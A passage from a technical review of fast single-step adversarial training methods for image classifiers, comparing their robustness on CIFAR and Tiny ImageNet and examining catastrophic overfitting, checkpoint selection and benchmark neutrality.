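| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 32 | 2.3 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 32 | 2.3 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94 ± 2.19 | 25.00 ± 0.14 | 18.15 ± 1.11 | 32 | 2.3 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 94 | 10.0 |
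| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 49 | 5.4 |
| GAT | 49.15 ± 0.15 | 22.06 ± 0.08 | 11.33 ± 0.06 | 48 | 4.0 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 49 | 4.3 |
| FGSM-RS with ConvergeSmooth | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 30 | 2.8 |
| FGSM-MEP with ConvergeSmooth | 45.35 ± 0.81 | 24.86 ± 0.28 | 18.23 ± 0.19 | 36 | 3.0 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 43 | 3.2 |
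| PGD, weights not averaged | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 116 | 7.9 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 117 | 7.9 |
| Reset rule with its base method | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 | 63 | not given |

LIET is a 2025 method that removes label information during training. Its inventors include Pan.

GradAlign was still robust in the benchmark, but it was slow. On Tiny ImageNet, it took two hours longer than PGD training and was almost two points less robust than PGD with averaged weights. N-FGSM was about a point more robust than GradAlign and took less than a quarter of the time. There is little reason to choose GradAlign over PGD or N-FGSM on that dataset.

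ConvergeSmooth did better than most of the other remedies. Added to FGSM-RS, it was more robust than N-FGSM on both CIFAR datasets and equally robust on Tiny ImageNet. The combination with FGSM-MEP, which had done best in Zhao and colleagues' own tests at 16/255, was weaker here than the one with FGSM-RS. It also used 21 GB of GPU memory on Tiny ImageNet, compared with under 5 GB for N-FGSM, which is more than many graphics cards have.

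NuAT was the most robust single-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, but close to the least robust on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, it scored 25.37% under PGD-10 but only 14.41% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. Jia and colleagues had seen a similar drop on CIFAR-100, so the problem is not limited to one codebase.

Small differences in training time mean little. FGSM-RS took slightly longer on CIFAR-10 without ConvergeSmooth than with it, although ConvergeSmooth adds computation.

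### Comparing with the right PGD row

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This is easy to show when PGD is trained without weight averaging, because even N-FGSM then beats it on all three datasets. But the benchmark uses averaged weights for N-FGSM, and averaging alone raises PGD's score on CIFAR-10 by six points.

The advantage of single-step methods mostly disappears against PGD with averaged weights. In the original benchmark, none of them beats it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET leads by only 0.11 points on Tiny ImageNet. N-FGSM and GradAlign both trail it by about 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, similar to their gap in earlier comparisons without averaging.

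### What the spread between seeds can show

A large standard deviation often means some runs collapsed. ELLE's average of 32.46% on CIFAR-10 probably isn't close to the score of any of its three runs. If two of them scored about the same, the average and standard deviation imply roughly 47% for those two and 3% for the third.

The same calculation for PGD-50 gives about 52% for the two good runs and 37% for the bad one. The bad network would therefore have looked moderately robust until someone tested it with AutoAttack. When ELLE works, it seems to produce networks about as robust as GradAlign's in half the time, but a user who trains only one network might get a bad run.

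A small standard deviation doesn't mean that training was stable. Plain FGSM varied by only 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, yet all three of Pan's runs with it under the same protocol collapsed. NuAT's spread on Tiny ImageNet was also small, but this was because all its runs were about equally poor.

### How choosing the best checkpoint hides collapses

Plain FGSM scored 37.28% in the benchmark because Pan and Yao kept its best checkpoint. De Jorge and colleagues tested the final network at the same radius and got 0.00%. Both results are correct. The final score shows that training did not stay robust, but a user who runs regular PGD tests can recover the best checkpoint.

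The per-epoch records show more failures than the table does. Pan counted a run as collapsed when its PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fell by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stayed below 10% for three epochs, while its FGSM accuracy remained above 30%. At least 11 of the benchmark's 63 CIFAR-10 runs met this definition, as did at least nine CIFAR-100 runs. The definition would miss gradual losses of robustness and collapses followed by a quick recovery, so the true number of failures may be higher.

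Choosing the best checkpoint also hides robust overfitting. When de Jorge and colleagues used a much longer schedule on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell from 48.48% at the best checkpoint to 36.56% at the end of training. That 12-point drop is far larger than most gaps between methods in the benchmark.

The selection can also go wrong in the other direction, by choosing a collapsed network whose gradients cause PGD-10 to miss attacks that would succeed. In one of Pan's runs, the chosen checkpoint scored 43.2% under PGD-10 on the held-out images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine similarity between its FGSM and PGD directions was 0.055. Pan suggests multiplying each checkpoint's PGD-10 score by this cosine when choosing among them, which would reduce this checkpoint's score from 43.2% to about 2.4%.

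That correction doesn't catch every case. The corrected score would have stayed high in the collapsed run that Pan thinks had memorised the held-out images, because the cosine there was still 0.854.

Standard accuracy can hint at whether a network collapsed. The plain FGSM checkpoints classified only 69% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, about nine points fewer than N-FGSM, probably because the best ones came from early in training. Pan's two collapsed networks scored over 92%, much higher than any network in the benchmark that had not collapsed. A table that gave the best scores, the final scores and the number of collapsed runs would make this kind of inference unnecessary.

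### How neutral is the benchmark?

Pan helped develop LIET and three other methods in the benchmark, all of which start the attack from universal perturbations (patterns that work on many images at once). Pan also helped develop one of the attacks used for testing, so the results for these four methods aren't independent. LIET is the most robust of the benchmark's single-step methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Pan's involvement doesn't show that the comparison is biased, and the code is public.

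Each method's settings are a greater concern. Pan and Yao standardise the training schedule but don't explain how they chose settings such as GradAlign's λ or the share of gradient entries that ZeroGrad removes. A method could do badly because its settings don't suit a 100-epoch run with soft labels.

The reset method had a tuning advantage over the others. Pan adjusted its penalties separately for each dataset and compared the versions by their AutoAttack scores on the test images. The other methods' scores came from the benchmark, without retuning. On CIFAR-100, where the rule made no resets, the method leads PGD with averaged weights by 0.25 points, but choosing the best of several settings could easily produce a margin that small.

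### What makes a remedy fail?

The benchmark tests only one radius, but the other comparisons show that a method can work in one setting and fail in another. Within each row below, the method and the rest of the setting stay nearly the same.

| What changes | Method and setting | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ε | NuAT, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
| Dataset | NuAT, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
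| Wider network | MultiGrad, CIFAR-10, 12/255 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet28-10 |
| Longer training | GradAlign with λ = 0.2, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Weaker penalty | GradAlign, WideResNet, CIFAR-100, 6/255 to 12/255 | 1.8 times the published λ | published λ |

The most consistent cause of failure is a larger perturbation radius. NuAT's accuracy under PGD-50-10 fell from 50.10% at 8/255 to 17.54% at 12/255 and 3.29% at 16/255, while GAT's fell from 50.98% to 14.93% and 1.25%. De Jorge and colleagues then kept both penalties but replaced the attack with N-FGSM's. Neither version collapsed, and at 16/255 they reached 29.19% and 27.87%. The penalties could therefore work at large radii, but they needed an attack with more noise.

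Some datasets are harder than others at the same radius. With the ResNet-18, plain FGSM started to fail at 4/255 on SVHN, 6/255 on CIFAR-100 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Pan attributes NuAT's failures on the harder datasets to an overly strong nuclear-norm penalty, a problem Pan also had to fix in the reset rule's base method.

Results on ImageNet conflict. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS collapse while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse, with robust accuracy of 16.49% for FGSM-RS and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Chance or small differences in training may explain the conflict. De Jorge and colleagues also found by accident that a different learning-rate schedule made N-FGSM more robust on ImageNet but didn't help the other two methods.

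Wider networks generally collapsed at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM, FGSM-RS and MultiGrad each first failed at a radius 2/255 smaller with the WideResNet than with the ResNet-18. Other parts of the design also matter. With VGG-16, an older type of network, plain FGSM still reached 44.0% at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255.

Longer training gives a method more chances to collapse, and it usually comes with a different learning-rate schedule. GradAlign with its usual λ of 0.2 collapsed in 200-epoch runs by three separate groups, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in runs of the same length. De Jorge and colleagues prevented the collapse by raising λ to 0.632, the value that the original rule for choosing λ gives for a 50% larger radius (12/255). N-FGSM did not collapse on the long schedule at 8/255 with its default settings, but it did in Abad Rocamora and colleagues'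 long runs at 18/255.

Starting from a pretrained network can eliminate catastrophic overfitting. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that plain FGSM stayed stable at 8/255 with every fine-tuning method tested. GradAlign had no collapse to prevent and, on average, did not make the networks more robust.

Penalty strength interacts with all these conditions. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the published values of λ led to collapses at radii between 6/255 and 12/255 but not at 14/255 or 16/255. The published λ grows with the radius, so the penalty was weaker at the radii where training collapsed. De Jorge and colleagues fixed these failures by using the value meant for a radius 2/255 larger, which is about 1.8 times as strong. On SVHN, the penalty made the same network give the same answer for every input, and strengthening it didn't help. A user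 who sees a GradAlign run fail therefore has to identify the kind of failure before changing λ.

This tuning takes time that fast training is supposed to save. Two GradAlign runs with different values of λ take about as much computation as one PGD-10 run. *SORA* argues that a fast method should work with the same settings on every dataset and network, and compares its rivals on that basis. This shows how well a method works without tuning, but can make it look worse than it is if its best settings vary. *SORA* also proposes a competing method and shares an author, Mohammad Hossein Rohban, with ZeroGrad, so its comparison is not a neutral test of either method.
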